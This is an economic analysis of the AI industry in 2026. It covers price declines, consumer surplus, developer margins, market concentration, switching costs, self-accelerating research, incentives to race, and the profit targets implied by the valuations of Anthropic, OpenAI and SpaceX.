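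*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers the full range of models on sale rather than the cheapest. List prices, adjusted for capability, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. Almost all of the fall came when developers released better models at prices close to those of older ones. Adjusted prices did not fall from January to July 2026, and Zhu could not establish a fall in the price per completed task. Because the study uses list prices, it would not detect larger discounts for big customers.

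A fall in price reduces profits only if it is larger than the fall in cost. To separate the effect of competition from that of lower costs, Gundlach and colleagues compared closed models with open-weight models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so companies cannot sell its use for much more than the cost of the computing. Prices fell slightly faster for closed models, which suggests that competition was reducing their margins. But better algorithms accounted for more of the total fall than competition did, so most of the fall seems to come from lower costs. A company without rivals could still have kept more of the savings for itself.

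In November 2025, open-weight models offered the best value at low and medium cost, while closed models mostly led at the top of the range. Developers can still charge for an advantage there, but it doesn't last long, so they have to keep releasing better models to keep charging high prices. On a test of difficult science questions, the price of achieving a score in the highest band fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest band. The cost of running the best model available rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

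### What users gain, and what developers have left

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated the consumer surplus from AI chatbots in the United States. In March 2026, they surveyed about 1,900 users, asking whether each would give up all such tools for a month in return for a sum chosen at random from seven options between $1 and $500. The answers implied an average value of $124.50 a month. Multiplied by 115 million users and twelve months, this comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Nguyen, in an update also called *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion. The increase since March came from new users, as the average value per user fell slightly.

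Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their $172 billion with an estimated $14.2 billion of worldwide consumer revenue from generative AI in 2025. On those figures, companies received less than 8% of the combined total, before paying their costs. They consider this consistent with Nordhaus's work. The comparison is rough because it sets a figure for American users in 2026 against worldwide revenue in 2025 and leaves out business customers, an important source of income for developers.

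Survey answers about hypothetical payments may also be unreliable. The total could be too low, since 12% of users refused to give up AI even for $500. The median user wanted only about $11 a month, so a minority of users get most of the value. Companies may be able to capture more of it by selling those users expensive subscriptions.

The survey asked about giving up every AI tool at once. Users have 2.6 tools on average, so losing one would matter much less to most of them. The value users placed on AI also did not differ significantly between those who used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. So a user may value AI at $124.50 a month and still be unwilling to pay much extra for any one company's version, as in the example of the two equal companies.

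Yet competition has not eliminated developers' margins. A gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, but before the cost of training new models. In *The Information*, Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* takes its figure from the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. If the 85% is a gross margin, customers pay nearly seven times what it costs to serve them.

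The prospectus also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the loss arose because the company's rising value forced it to revalue notes it had issued to investors. Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion. This positive cash flow is hard to reconcile with the simple example, in which equal companies undercut each other until nothing is left.

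### Amodei's account of how AI companies will profit

In early 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview why he expected AI companies to make money (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). In his example, which used invented round numbers, a company spends $100 billion a year on computing, half on serving customers and half on training new models. If serving customers brings in $150 billion of revenue, the company makes a profit of $50 billion.

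Companies must order computing power a year or two before they know how much customers will want. If demand is higher than expected, more of the computing power goes to customers and profits rise, while lower demand leaves companies with plenty for research but causes them to lose money. Amodei therefore attributes profits and losses in this industry largely to errors in forecasting demand.

Amodei also explained how a company can lose money while every one of its models is profitable. A model might cost $1 billion to train, then bring in $4 billion and cost another $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. But in the year the model earns that money, the company may be spending $10 billion to train its successor. He expects the losses to end once training costs stop growing so quickly.

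He expects three or perhaps four companies to share the market, as in cloud computing, because entry requires enormous amounts of money and skill. A newcomer would have to spend perhaps $100 billion, and its arrival would reduce the market's profit margins. He also argues that AI models differ more than cloud services do, so customers have reasons other than price to choose between them.

Amodei compared the result to a Cournot equilibrium, in which companies decide how much to supply and the price settles at the level where customers buy all of it. Companies have less reason to undercut each other than in the earlier example, because a company without spare computing power cannot serve its rival's customers. The table assumes that the most any customer would pay is 100, that each further customer would pay 1 less than the one before, and that serving each one costs 5.

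| Equal companies | Price | Profit of each | Companies' part of the possible gain | Users' part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 52.5 | 2,256 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 36.7 | 1,003 | 44% | 44% |
| 3 | 28.8 | 564 | 38% | 56% |
| 4 | 24.0 | 361 | 32% | 64% |

The rest of the gain is lost, because some customers who would pay more than 5 go without the service. With three companies, the gross margin is 83%, so a margin as high as Anthropic's can exist alongside real competition. If there were a thousand times as many customers at every price, each company would earn a thousand times as much without beating the others.

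This is much better for the abundance argument than undercutting is, but a company would still gain a lot by driving out the other two. It would earn 2,256 instead of 564, and that fourfold increase would be the same however large the market became. If failure left it with nothing, a risk-neutral company should accept up to a 75% chance of failure, compared with the 44% limit in the earlier example of a bid for 90%. Drexler's A and B divide a total that stays the same size however they split it, but companies can earn more in total when there are fewer of them. Three companies together earn 1,692 in this market, and a single one earns a third more because it no longer has to compete on price.

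Patel doubted that the profits would last. He argued that a developer's margin depends on how good the next best model is, so a company that stopped training new models would stay profitable for perhaps two months. Amodei disagreed that profits require endless progress. Anthropic's later cash flow supports his claim that a developer can make money while still investing heavily, but it doesn't settle the disagreement because Anthropic was still releasing better models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

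If Patel is right, a developer that slows down alone soon loses its profits, but companies that slow down together could earn more. In Amodei's first example, halving the training budget would raise profits from $50 billion to $75 billion if customers stayed and no outsider caught up. Cheap rivals make it hard to keep outsiders from catching up.

### Whether several companies can prosper at once

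The commercial evidence from 2026 gives Amodei some support. By his account, Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. OpenAI's quarterly revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion, as demand picked up for its newer models and business products, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Growth at one developer has not required decline at the other. But Anthropic's growth slowed in that quarter, so the two may also have been taking customers from each other. OpenAI's losses also widened, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

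Strong demand protects margins as long as computing power is scarce. This may help explain why Zhu's index stopped falling in early 2026, although the data are not enough to establish the cause. The protection would weaken if companies built more capacity than customers wanted, because each would then have idle computers and a reason to undercut the others. Prices showed signs of pressure by August 2026, when PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen prices within six weeks.

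A developer's profits are protected for longer when its customers find it costly to switch. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a business that builds products on one developer's model learns that model's strengths and weaknesses, and would have to repeat much of this learning with another. If switching costs the customer 20 in the two-company example, its current supplier can charge up to 25 instead of 5. In the paper's theoretical model, a developer may therefore charge little at first, so that customers gain experience with its model and stay when a rival appears. Keeping them is harder if that experience carries over to other models. Businesses with complex products are probably more tied to one supplier than ordinary chatbot users are.

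Protection of this kind could ease racing, because a company that falls slightly behind keeps its existing customers and most of its income. Rapid growth in demand does less to ease it, because growth raises the leader's profits as well as those of the companies behind, and new customers have no ties to any company yet.

Amodei himself raised the possibility that none of these protections would last once AI became much more advanced. If AI systems could build new AI systems with little human help, almost anyone might be able to produce a good model, or most other products. Profits would then disappear across the economy, while people became extremely rich as consumers. A developer that expected this would have little commercial reason to race for the final stage of AI development, but a strong reason to earn as much as it could before then.

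## Whether the leading AI company takes most of the market

Amodei forecasts that three or four companies will share the market, but he would be wrong if one of them pulled far enough ahead to take most of it. AI would then be a winner-take-most market, in which the leading company earns far more than its advantage in quality would suggest. The contested share would be close to 100%, which is nearly the worst case for the abundance argument.

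### Who has led since 2023

OpenAI had most of the market at first. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that OpenAI's models accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, with 39% going through OpenAI and 30% through Microsoft. Its technical lead did not last. By November 2024, sixteen developers had produced models that scored higher than the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, which ranks models by which of two answers users prefer. First place changed hands at least four times in 2024. Anthropic took it briefly in March and Google in early August, and OpenAI won it back both times. The gaps were small, with the first-place model expected to win only about 58% of comparisons against the fourth-place model.

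Business customers moved more slowly. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveys companies about the models they use and found that OpenAI's share fell from 50% to 34% by late 2024 (Willison, 2024). By mid-2025 it was 25%, and Anthropic led with 32%, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025). But a16z, another venture capital firm, surveyed large companies and found that OpenAI still received about 56% of their spending.

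Payment records are probably more reliable than surveys. Ramp, which handles card and invoice payments for American businesses, tracks the share of its customers that pay each developer. On this measure, Anthropic first overtook OpenAI in April 2026, by 34.4% to 32.3% (Axios, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, 2026), and was still ahead in October, by 44.8% to 40.6% (Kharazian, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, 2026). Ramp changed its method in between, so the growth from April to October is approximate.

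These are shares of businesses, not of revenue. Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that any payment during the month counts, so a business that spends $20 counts as much as one that spends $2 million. The difference matters a lot because, among the businesses in Ramp's data, 1% provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from the whole group.

ChatGPT has kept its lead among consumers, but the lead has shrunk. Its share of visits to generative AI websites fell from 86.6% in January 2025 to 52.7% in late May 2026, according to figures from the web analytics company Similarweb reported by PPC Land. Google's Gemini gained the most. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* shows its share rising from under 9% to 27–28% in the year to May 2026.

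The best recent figures on software developers' use of AI come from OpenRouter, which passes their requests to many companies' models. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, found that no company had as much as a fifth of OpenRouter's traffic in July 2026.

| Customers | What the share counts | Date | Leader | Others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Businesses | Ramp customers that pay the developer | October 2026 | Anthropic, 44.8% | OpenAI, 40.6%; SpaceXAI, 6.3% |
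| Consumers | Visits to generative AI websites | May 2026 | ChatGPT, 52.7% | Gemini, 27–28% |
| Software developers | Use through OpenRouter | July 2026 | Largest provider, 19% | Each below 16% |

Since 2023, the leader in model quality has changed often, while the leader among businesses has changed once and the leader among consumers has not changed. Customers don't switch every time a better model comes out, but many do over a year or two.

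### How concentrated the market is

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal companies score 4 × 25² = 2,500. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

In the consumer figures, ChatGPT's 52.7% share contributes 2,777 to the index and Gemini's share, taken as 27.5%, contributes 756, so the index is at least 3,530. A year earlier, ChatGPT's 76.4% share alone contributed 5,837. The chatbot market is therefore still highly concentrated, but much less so than it was. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, and that number rose from 1.7 to 2.8.

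Akimitsu's figures for the whole industry are far lower. The index across developers of frontier models was about 490 in 2025, roughly what 20 companies of equal size would produce. It is based on how many frontier models each organisation released, so a model that hardly anyone uses counts as much as a popular one. The figure is good evidence that many organisations can build these models, but weak evidence of who earns money from them.

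Weighting by use on OpenRouter gives 1,149, equivalent to about nine companies of equal size. This is closer to a measure of market share, although people who choose a service for switching between models are probably less loyal than most customers, and they also favour different models. Chinese open-weight models had about 66% of OpenRouter's traffic, whereas *Enterprise LLM API market share by usage (leading providers)*, published in The Pulse by 42neurons, summarises a survey that put them at only 1% of business use. The survey figure may be older, but timing seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

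When Akimitsu groups the same model releases by country, the index rises from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only 23 models released up to July. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 models and American ones 68, which gives an index of about 4,000. The country index measures how far AI development is confined to two countries. It counts Anthropic and OpenAI as a single actor, so it doesn't indicate whether one of them will beat the other.

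### High training costs and rich rivals

The oldest reason to expect a single winner is that a model is expensive to train but cheap to run. If training costs $10 billion, a company with 100 million customers has to recover $100 from each, while one with 10 million has to recover $1,000. The larger company can charge less or spend more on its next model. Korinek and Vipra add that one model can serve many industries, from copyediting to health advice, which spreads the training cost over more customers.

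These costs have also grown quickly. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and report that this spending was roughly tripling each year. At that rate, a leading model would cost nearly $4 billion to train in 2026, not counting failed experiments and staff.

Abundance could solve this problem, since a larger market can support more companies, but that depends on what happens to training costs. In the earlier example of companies that choose how much to supply, three companies earn 564 each and four would earn 361 each. If training a model costs 400, there is room for three companies but not four. With ten times as many customers and the same training cost, there is room for fourteen. But if the companies respond by spending ten times as much on training, there is again room for only three.

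AI has so far looked more like the second case, because developers have put much of their growing income into larger models. That suggests a few large companies will share the market, as Amodei expects, though not necessarily that one will dominate. Korinek and Vipra note that training costs can't grow faster than the rest of the economy forever, so the pressure may eventually ease.

High costs do little to keep out rivals who can pay them. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 model had reached the top three on the leaderboard. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough. Musk's AI business, now called SpaceXAI, grew quickly again in October 2026, when the share of Ramp's customers paying it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. Kharazian thinks it has an immense advantage in computing power and expects a three-way race.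 Incumbents can try to cut off their rivals' funding. In its October 2024 funding round, OpenAI insisted that investors not back its rivals, which would have made little sense if it thought they would find funding anyway.

### Learning from users

A developer with more users collects more feedback on where its model fails, and can use this to improve the next one. If better models attract more users, a small lead could grow until the leader has nearly all users. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, model this loop and find that it can produce a natural monopoly, where the technology itself leads to a single supplier without any unfair conduct.

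In one model, each customer picks one supplier, and a company with better AI attracts more customers. Serving them produces data, which the company combines with computing power to improve its AI, but the data gradually goes out of date. If companies gather useful data slowly relative to how fast it goes out of date, small leads fade and several companies survive. If they gather it fast enough, the leader pulls further ahead until it has the whole market.

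With four companies and Zhang and Zhang's numbers, 1% more capability raises a company's share of customers by about 1.9%, and 1% more data raises the growth of its capability by about 0.85%. Multiplying the two gives a feedback strength of about 1.6. The market tips towards one company if this exceeds the force pulling companies back together, which they set at 0.6. The market should therefore tip, but they describe their baseline as stable. The force that is supposed to pull companies together is a penalty for falling behind, yet in their simulations it speeds up the decline of the companies that trail. The general mechanism is plausible, but the threshold doesn't look reliable enough to show whether the real industry would tip towards one company.

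The simulations also depend on rivals barely responding. In one, a company permanently raises its research spending by half while its three competitors keep theirs the same, and it takes nearly the whole market within five years. Zhang and Zhang calculate that the others would have to spend about 1.7 times as much as before to hold their position. That is expensive, but real competitors do respond. Korinek and Vipra observed that OpenAI repeatedly released updates soon after losing first place on the leaderboard.

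Korinek and Vipra also see a risk that the market will tip towards one company, but they think other forces may outweigh this tendency. The two papers differ most over whether a rival can compete without the leader's data. Zhang and Zhang assume that extra computing power is a poor substitute for missing data. Korinek and Vipra suggest that computing power can replace some of that data, because AI systems can generate synthetic data for training. They also emphasise the data that big technology companies already hold, such as emails, searches and documents. Such data would help Google catch up with whichever chatbot has the most users.

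ChatGPT's record is the best available test of the feedback loop. In January 2025 it had more than six times as many visits as all its competitors together, and presumably far more feedback. If this feedback had been decisive, ChatGPT's lead should have grown, but its share fell by 34 percentage points in 16 months. The loop may be stronger in programming, where a developer can check whether the model's code works. In the survey that The Pulse by 42neurons summarised, Anthropic had 54% of business use for coding and OpenAI had about 21%. But Anthropic's lead could just as easily come from having a better product.

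Another result of Zhang and Zhang's model depends less on the threshold and supports Patel's view that profits require continual improvement. With four companies and overall progress of 10% a year, if the leader stops improving, its AI loses nearly 30% of its value a year only because its competitors keep improving.

### Whether customers stay

Ordinary users also face switching costs, like the businesses that Xu and colleagues describe. If a chatbot stores their past conversations and preferences, moving to a new one means starting without that record.

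The evidence that stored context keeps customers from switching is mixed. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the share of new users still on Anthropic's claude.ai after six months rose from 25% to 45%. The rise could reflect stored context or a better product, and more than half of new users still leave. For coding tools, Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* describes OpenAI's Codex as doing the same tasks as its competitor for less money, and describes switching costs as minimal.

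Many businesses pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2026, 56.8% of Ramp's customers paid for some form of AI, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both, which is about half of those paying for AI. Kharazian, in *Anthropic's breakout month*, had earlier put the overlap at 16%, up from 8% a year before. He suggested that businesses might be using different models for different tasks, or trying out a second supplier before settling on one. The overlap has apparently kept growing, which favours the first explanation, but the comparison is uncertain because Ramp changed its method.

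When customers use several AI models, a permanent winner is less likely. A company in second place also keeps some income, so losing the lead is less of a disaster, which reduces the pressure to race. But customers who already pay both the leader and the runner-up can quickly move most of their spending from one to the other. This makes each new release more important and gives developers more reason to hurry.

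Network effects seem weak in AI. They helped social networks grow into near-monopolies because people find a network more useful when their friends are on it, but a chatbot gives the same answer whether or not the user's friends use it. Popularity may still help indirectly, since software companies build tools for popular models first and employees like to use at work what they know from home. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) calls consumer adoption a "powerful flywheel" that brings AI into workplaces. Yet Anthropic overtook OpenAI among businesses in 2026, even though OpenAI had about half of all consumer visits and Anthropic had a small fraction.

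Control of distribution may matter more. Google can offer Gemini to people who already use its search engine and phones, which probably helped Gemini triple its share in a year. But wide distribution doesn't guarantee a large share. Microsoft builds Copilot into Windows and Office, yet Copilot had only 1.1% of AI website visits in January 2026, according to PPC Land. That figure leaves out use inside those programs, but it is still a poor result for a company with Microsoft's reach.

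Computing power offers a stronger means of control because every developer needs it. Akimitsu reports that one company supplies about 86% of the specialised chips used for AI, and that three companies have 63% of the cloud market. Korinek and Vipra worry that companies which own such inputs could use them to favour their own models. Their figures from late 2023 show that the chip maker Nvidia dominated the market and supplied all the leading developers. A chip maker that earns its money from many developers would be worse off if one of them became its only customer, so concentration in chips may help keep several developers in business. A cloud company that trains its own models has less reason to treat all developers equally.

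### Imitation and open weights

A technical lead is worth less if competitors can copy it. They can learn from published research, hire the leader's staff, or train their own models on the leader's outputs, a method called distillation. Sixteen developers passed the original GPT-4 within about 20 months, which suggests that such knowledge spreads quickly, although it doesn't show how much of their progress came from copying rather than independent work.

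Open-weight models limit how long anyone can charge for a given capability. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used benchmark scores to estimate that, on 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed model on sale. That open-weight model was Chinese, and the best American one was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. Open-weight models must be further behind the models that companies keep in-house.

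Customers seem to place a high value on even a three-month lead. Menlo Ventures' survey *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025) found business spending consolidating around a few closed models. In October 2026, the most capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic still took 69.5% of the spending that Kharazian tracked, slightly more than the month before. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that demand for cheaper Chinese models had not visibly reduced the number of businesses paying either company. For now, open-weight models seem to limit what developers can charge for older capabilities without doing much to reduce the top developers' lead.

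The supply of open-weight models also depends on companies continuing to give them away. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could afford to give away its Llama models because it earns its money from advertising, and that as a latecomer it had no better way to become relevant. Xu and colleagues note that Meta released Muse Spark in 2026 without making its weights available. OpenAI, by contrast, has become somewhat more open, releasing open-weight models alongside its closed ones. More companies may stop sharing their best work as they approach the frontier.

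### AI that speeds up AI research

The other forces have operated since 2023 without giving one company most of the market, but self-accelerating research could. If a developer's AI can do much of the work to build better AI, the company with the best model also has the best automated researchers, and it can run as many copies as its computers allow.

Suppose two companies follow the same path three months apart, and AI makes research ten times as fast once the AI reaches a certain level. The follower is still three months behind, but the leader now makes as much progress in those three months as used to take two and a half years. A gap in progress that customers once hardly noticed has become ten times as large, even though the follower is no slower than the leader was at the same stage.

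The lead in time also grows if the leader can use the money its better product brings in to buy more computing power than the follower had at that stage. A lead that grows this way is the kind that could produce a lasting monopoly. In Gan's 18-month scenario, a company three months ahead would be the only one with AI better than human scientists for three months, a sixth as long as the whole transition.

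Several things could keep self-accelerating research from widening the leader's lead. Improvements may get harder to find as fast as AI gets better at finding them. Experiments also need computing power, which extra AI researchers can use more efficiently but can't create, so a rival with more of it might overtake the leader. A follower can also use the leader's model for its own research if the leader sells access. But a leader that believed in self-accelerating research would have good reason not to sell. Open-weight models lag products on sale by three months, but they could be further behind a model the leader kept to itself.

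Market shares from 2023 to 2026 are therefore weak evidence about this force, because people still did most of the research then. They show that data, scale and distribution were not enough to keep one company in front during that period. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it must get AI to improve AI or lose to its rivals, which suggests that at least one leading developer takes the possibility seriously.

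### Racing for a prize that may not exist

Companies decide whether to race based on how they expect the market to be split, so they may race even if they end up sharing it. Suppose two equal companies compete for a market worth 100. Either can raise its chance of finishing first from 50% to 60% by cutting back on testing, but the expense and added risk are equivalent to losing 3. If they expect the leader to get 90 and the other company 10, the extra chance is worth 10% of 80, or 8, so cutting back is worthwhile. If they expect a split of 55 to 45, the extra chance is worth only 1, so it isn't.

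A company that is unsure should hurry if it thinks there is more than about a 29% chance of the 90 to 10 split. It should therefore race even if it thinks a shared market is more than twice as likely as a single winner. If both companies reason this way, their efforts cancel out, and each is back to a 50% chance of leading but worse off by 3. If the market then splits 55 to 45, both will have run the risk for a 90% share that neither could have won.

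As in most of the earlier models, a larger market does not ease racing. The threshold stays at 29% if the cost of hurrying grows with the market. If the cost is fixed, the company should race even for the 55 to 45 split.

There are signs that developers think this way. Korinek and Vipra argue that future rewards may be so large that it is "understandable that companies are racing to pursue incumbency". In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) argue that developers expect the best general model to capture the vast majority of the market, which encourages them to test too little and under-report risks so they can release sooner. The paper offers little direct evidence of what developers believe, and several of its authors work at Martian, which would benefit if customers spread their requests over many models, as the paper recommends. But the reasoning does not require every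 developer to be convinced, since a 30% chance is enough in the example.

Better evidence that the market is shared should in principle calm such a company, but someone who expects AI research to accelerate can accept every figure in the table of market shares and still regard them as temporary. Only evidence about how research will go would bring that person's estimate below 29%, and nobody will have that evidence until AI is doing most of the research.

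## What investors in AI companies expect to be paid

Investors in the leading AI companies have bought shares at prices that make sense only if profits become enormous, so a developer that settles for a modest share of the market may disappoint them. Drexler's rivals A and B don't owe investors a return, so they can be satisfied with half.

### From a valuation to a profit target

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Suppose the buyers want a return of 12% a year, the rate that Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, assumed in an analysis for the data company PitchBook. If they receive no dividends for five years, the company would have to be worth $1.5 trillion × 1.12⁵, or $2.64 trillion, by late 2031. Suppose investors will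 then pay 25 times its yearly profit, which is fairly normal for a large, growing company. Its profit would then have to be $2.64 trillion / 25, or about $106 billion a year.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. Mowshowitz gives its adjusted operating margin as 11%, which would mean a profit of about $7.5 billion a year. That profit has to grow about fourteenfold in five years, and probably more, because adjusted figures leave out some costs. If Anthropic eventually kept 30% of its revenue as profit, it would need revenue of about $350 billion a year, five times the present rate.

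The answer depends heavily on the multiple, as the table shows for a 12% return over five years.

| Starting valuation | Yearly profit needed at 15 times profit | At 25 times | At 35 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, $1.25 trillion | $147 billion | $88 billion | $63 billion |
| Anthropic at $83 a share, $1.5 trillion | $176 billion | $106 billion | $76 billion |
| Anthropic at $110 a share, $2 trillion | $234 billion | $140 billion | $100 billion |

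Rolfes made a stricter calculation in June, when Anthropic's valuation was $965 billion. He assumed that growth would slow to 3% a year after 2030, which implies a multiple of only about 11, and concluded that Anthropic would need $120–135 billion of free cash flow in 2030. He estimated that this would require $345–450 billion of revenue, and noted that no software company of this size had grown so fast for so long.

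If a company's target is a dollar amount, abundance can ease racing in a way that is missing from most of the earlier models, because the absolute size of the market matters. A company that needs $350 billion in revenue must capture 70% of a $500 billion market but less than 18% of a $2 trillion one, so in the larger market it can leave plenty for its rivals.

The relief doesn't last, however, because investors raise the share price as soon as they expect the larger market. Anthropic's shares traded above $110 on 1 December, less than two weeks after they were listed. At a multiple of 25, that raised the profit needed from $106 billion to $140 billion. Only growth that investors didn't expect makes the target easier to reach, and investors in AI already expect a lot of growth. When Anthropic's revenue turned out to have grown by 45% in three months, its estimated value on prediction markets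 fell by about 4%, according to Mowshowitz.

### What the developers have raised and what they owe

OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have valuations of the same order as Anthropic's but much less revenue from AI.

| Company | Valuation | Revenue | Share listing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | $1.5 trillion in November 2026 | $17 billion in the third quarter | On Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 |
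| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion in November 2026 | $10 billion in the third quarter | Not before 2027 |
| SpaceX | About $1.25 trillion in June 2026, of which xAI $250 billion | xAI only, about $3.2 billion a year | Prospectus public by June 2026 |

According to Rolfes's figures for SpaceX, xAI is valued at 78 times its yearly revenue, compared with about 20 times for Anthropic in the same month, although anyone who buys SpaceX shares is also paying for rockets and satellites.

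Anthropic needs new money least. It had $131 billion on hand before its listing, according to Mowshowitz, and the listing and a simultaneous private share sale raised $119.5 billion before expenses. But PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports that the company has committed $518 billion to computing power over the next decade, and must pay most of this whether or not it uses the capacity. Mowshowitz, reading a later version of the prospectus, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Even the lower figure averages $52 billion a year, about three quarters of current revenue. Collins's *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* (2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors to expect spending that "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance".

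OpenAI depends much more on its investors. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company had given investors a revenue figure $20 billion higher in September. The higher figure apparently counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, so the two companies' revenues are not strictly comparable. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections.

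OpenAI's adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial site 金融界. Revenue grew faster than the loss, so the loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09.

To pay for this, OpenAI is seeking up to $30 billion in a round led by investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). It had raised half of that by 12 November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The full amount would cover less than nine months of operating losses at the third-quarter rate, though an operating loss is not the same as cash spent. A year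 ago, in November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

Fixed payments for computing are much like debt, since a company that grows too slowly still owes them. *We Should Slow Down*, a blog post by a supporter of the 2026 campaign for pacing, argues that debts and valuations push OpenAI and Anthropic forward whether or not they want to go, and that only government can slow them down. This pressure is real, but it seems to apply more to OpenAI than to Anthropic, which could pay its computing bills for several years from the cash it already has.

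Google and Meta, by contrast, can pay for AI out of other businesses, mainly advertising. Google's parent, Alphabet, earned about $132 billion in profit in 2025, more than the profit Anthropic has to reach by 2031 in the main example, and Meta earned about $60 billion. Either company could slow its AI work for a year without having to persuade anyone to lend it money. They also have less to gain from a desperate gamble, because they would still have large businesses if they lost the AI race.

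Companies that can afford to wait don't necessarily hurry less, and they can also afford to race for longer. AI threatens Google's search business, so Google has existing profits to protect as well as new ones to earn. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta through his voting shares, said in 2025 that he would rather misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars than be late to superintelligence.

### What a delay costs shareholders

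The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of what pacing would cost shareholders. If all of Anthropic's future profits arrived a year late but were otherwise unchanged, shareholders who require a return of 12% a year would value the company at 1/1.12 of its current value, a loss of 10.7%, or about $160 billion. A three-month delay would cost 2.8%, or about $42 billion.

A shareholder can weigh that cost against the chance of a disaster that makes the shares worthless. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. If the risk is 20%, a one-year delay pays off for the shareholder only if it lowers the risk to about 10%, because 0.90 / 1.12 is roughly 0.80. A three-month delay has to lower it only to just under 18%. So even investors who care only about money should accept a short delay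 that lowers the risk moderately, but a long delay has to lower it much more.

This assumes that every developer waits and that shareholders believe the risk is 20%. A company that waits alone also loses customers, and Patel thought its profits might last only about two months. Few shareholders would have valued a company at $1.5 trillion if they believed the risk was that high.

### Why venture funds want extreme successes

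Venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies, have a further reason to dislike a modest assured share, because most of their investments do badly. Horsley Bridge, which invests in many such funds, examined about 7,000 of their investments from 1985 to 2014. About half lost money, while the 6% that returned at least ten times the sum invested produced about 60% of all the money returned.

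Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies. Ten return nothing, seven return $5 million each and two return $20 million each. The fund has recovered $75 million of its $100 million, so whether it makes a profit depends on the last company. That company can accept a secure position that returns ten times the investment, or $50 million, or it can try to dominate its market, with a 10% chance of returning $500 million and a 90% chance of returning nothing.

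The average is $50 million in both cases, so a risk-neutral investor would be indifferent, but the fund's managers would prefer the attempt at dominance. Managers typically keep 20% of the fund's overall profit and pay nothing towards a loss. The secure position gives the fund a profit of $25 million, of which the managers get $5 million. The attempt at dominance gives them a 10% chance of $95 million, or $9.5 million on average. Success would also make the fund famous, whereas few people would put money into the next fund of managers who took ten years to turn $100 million into $125 million.

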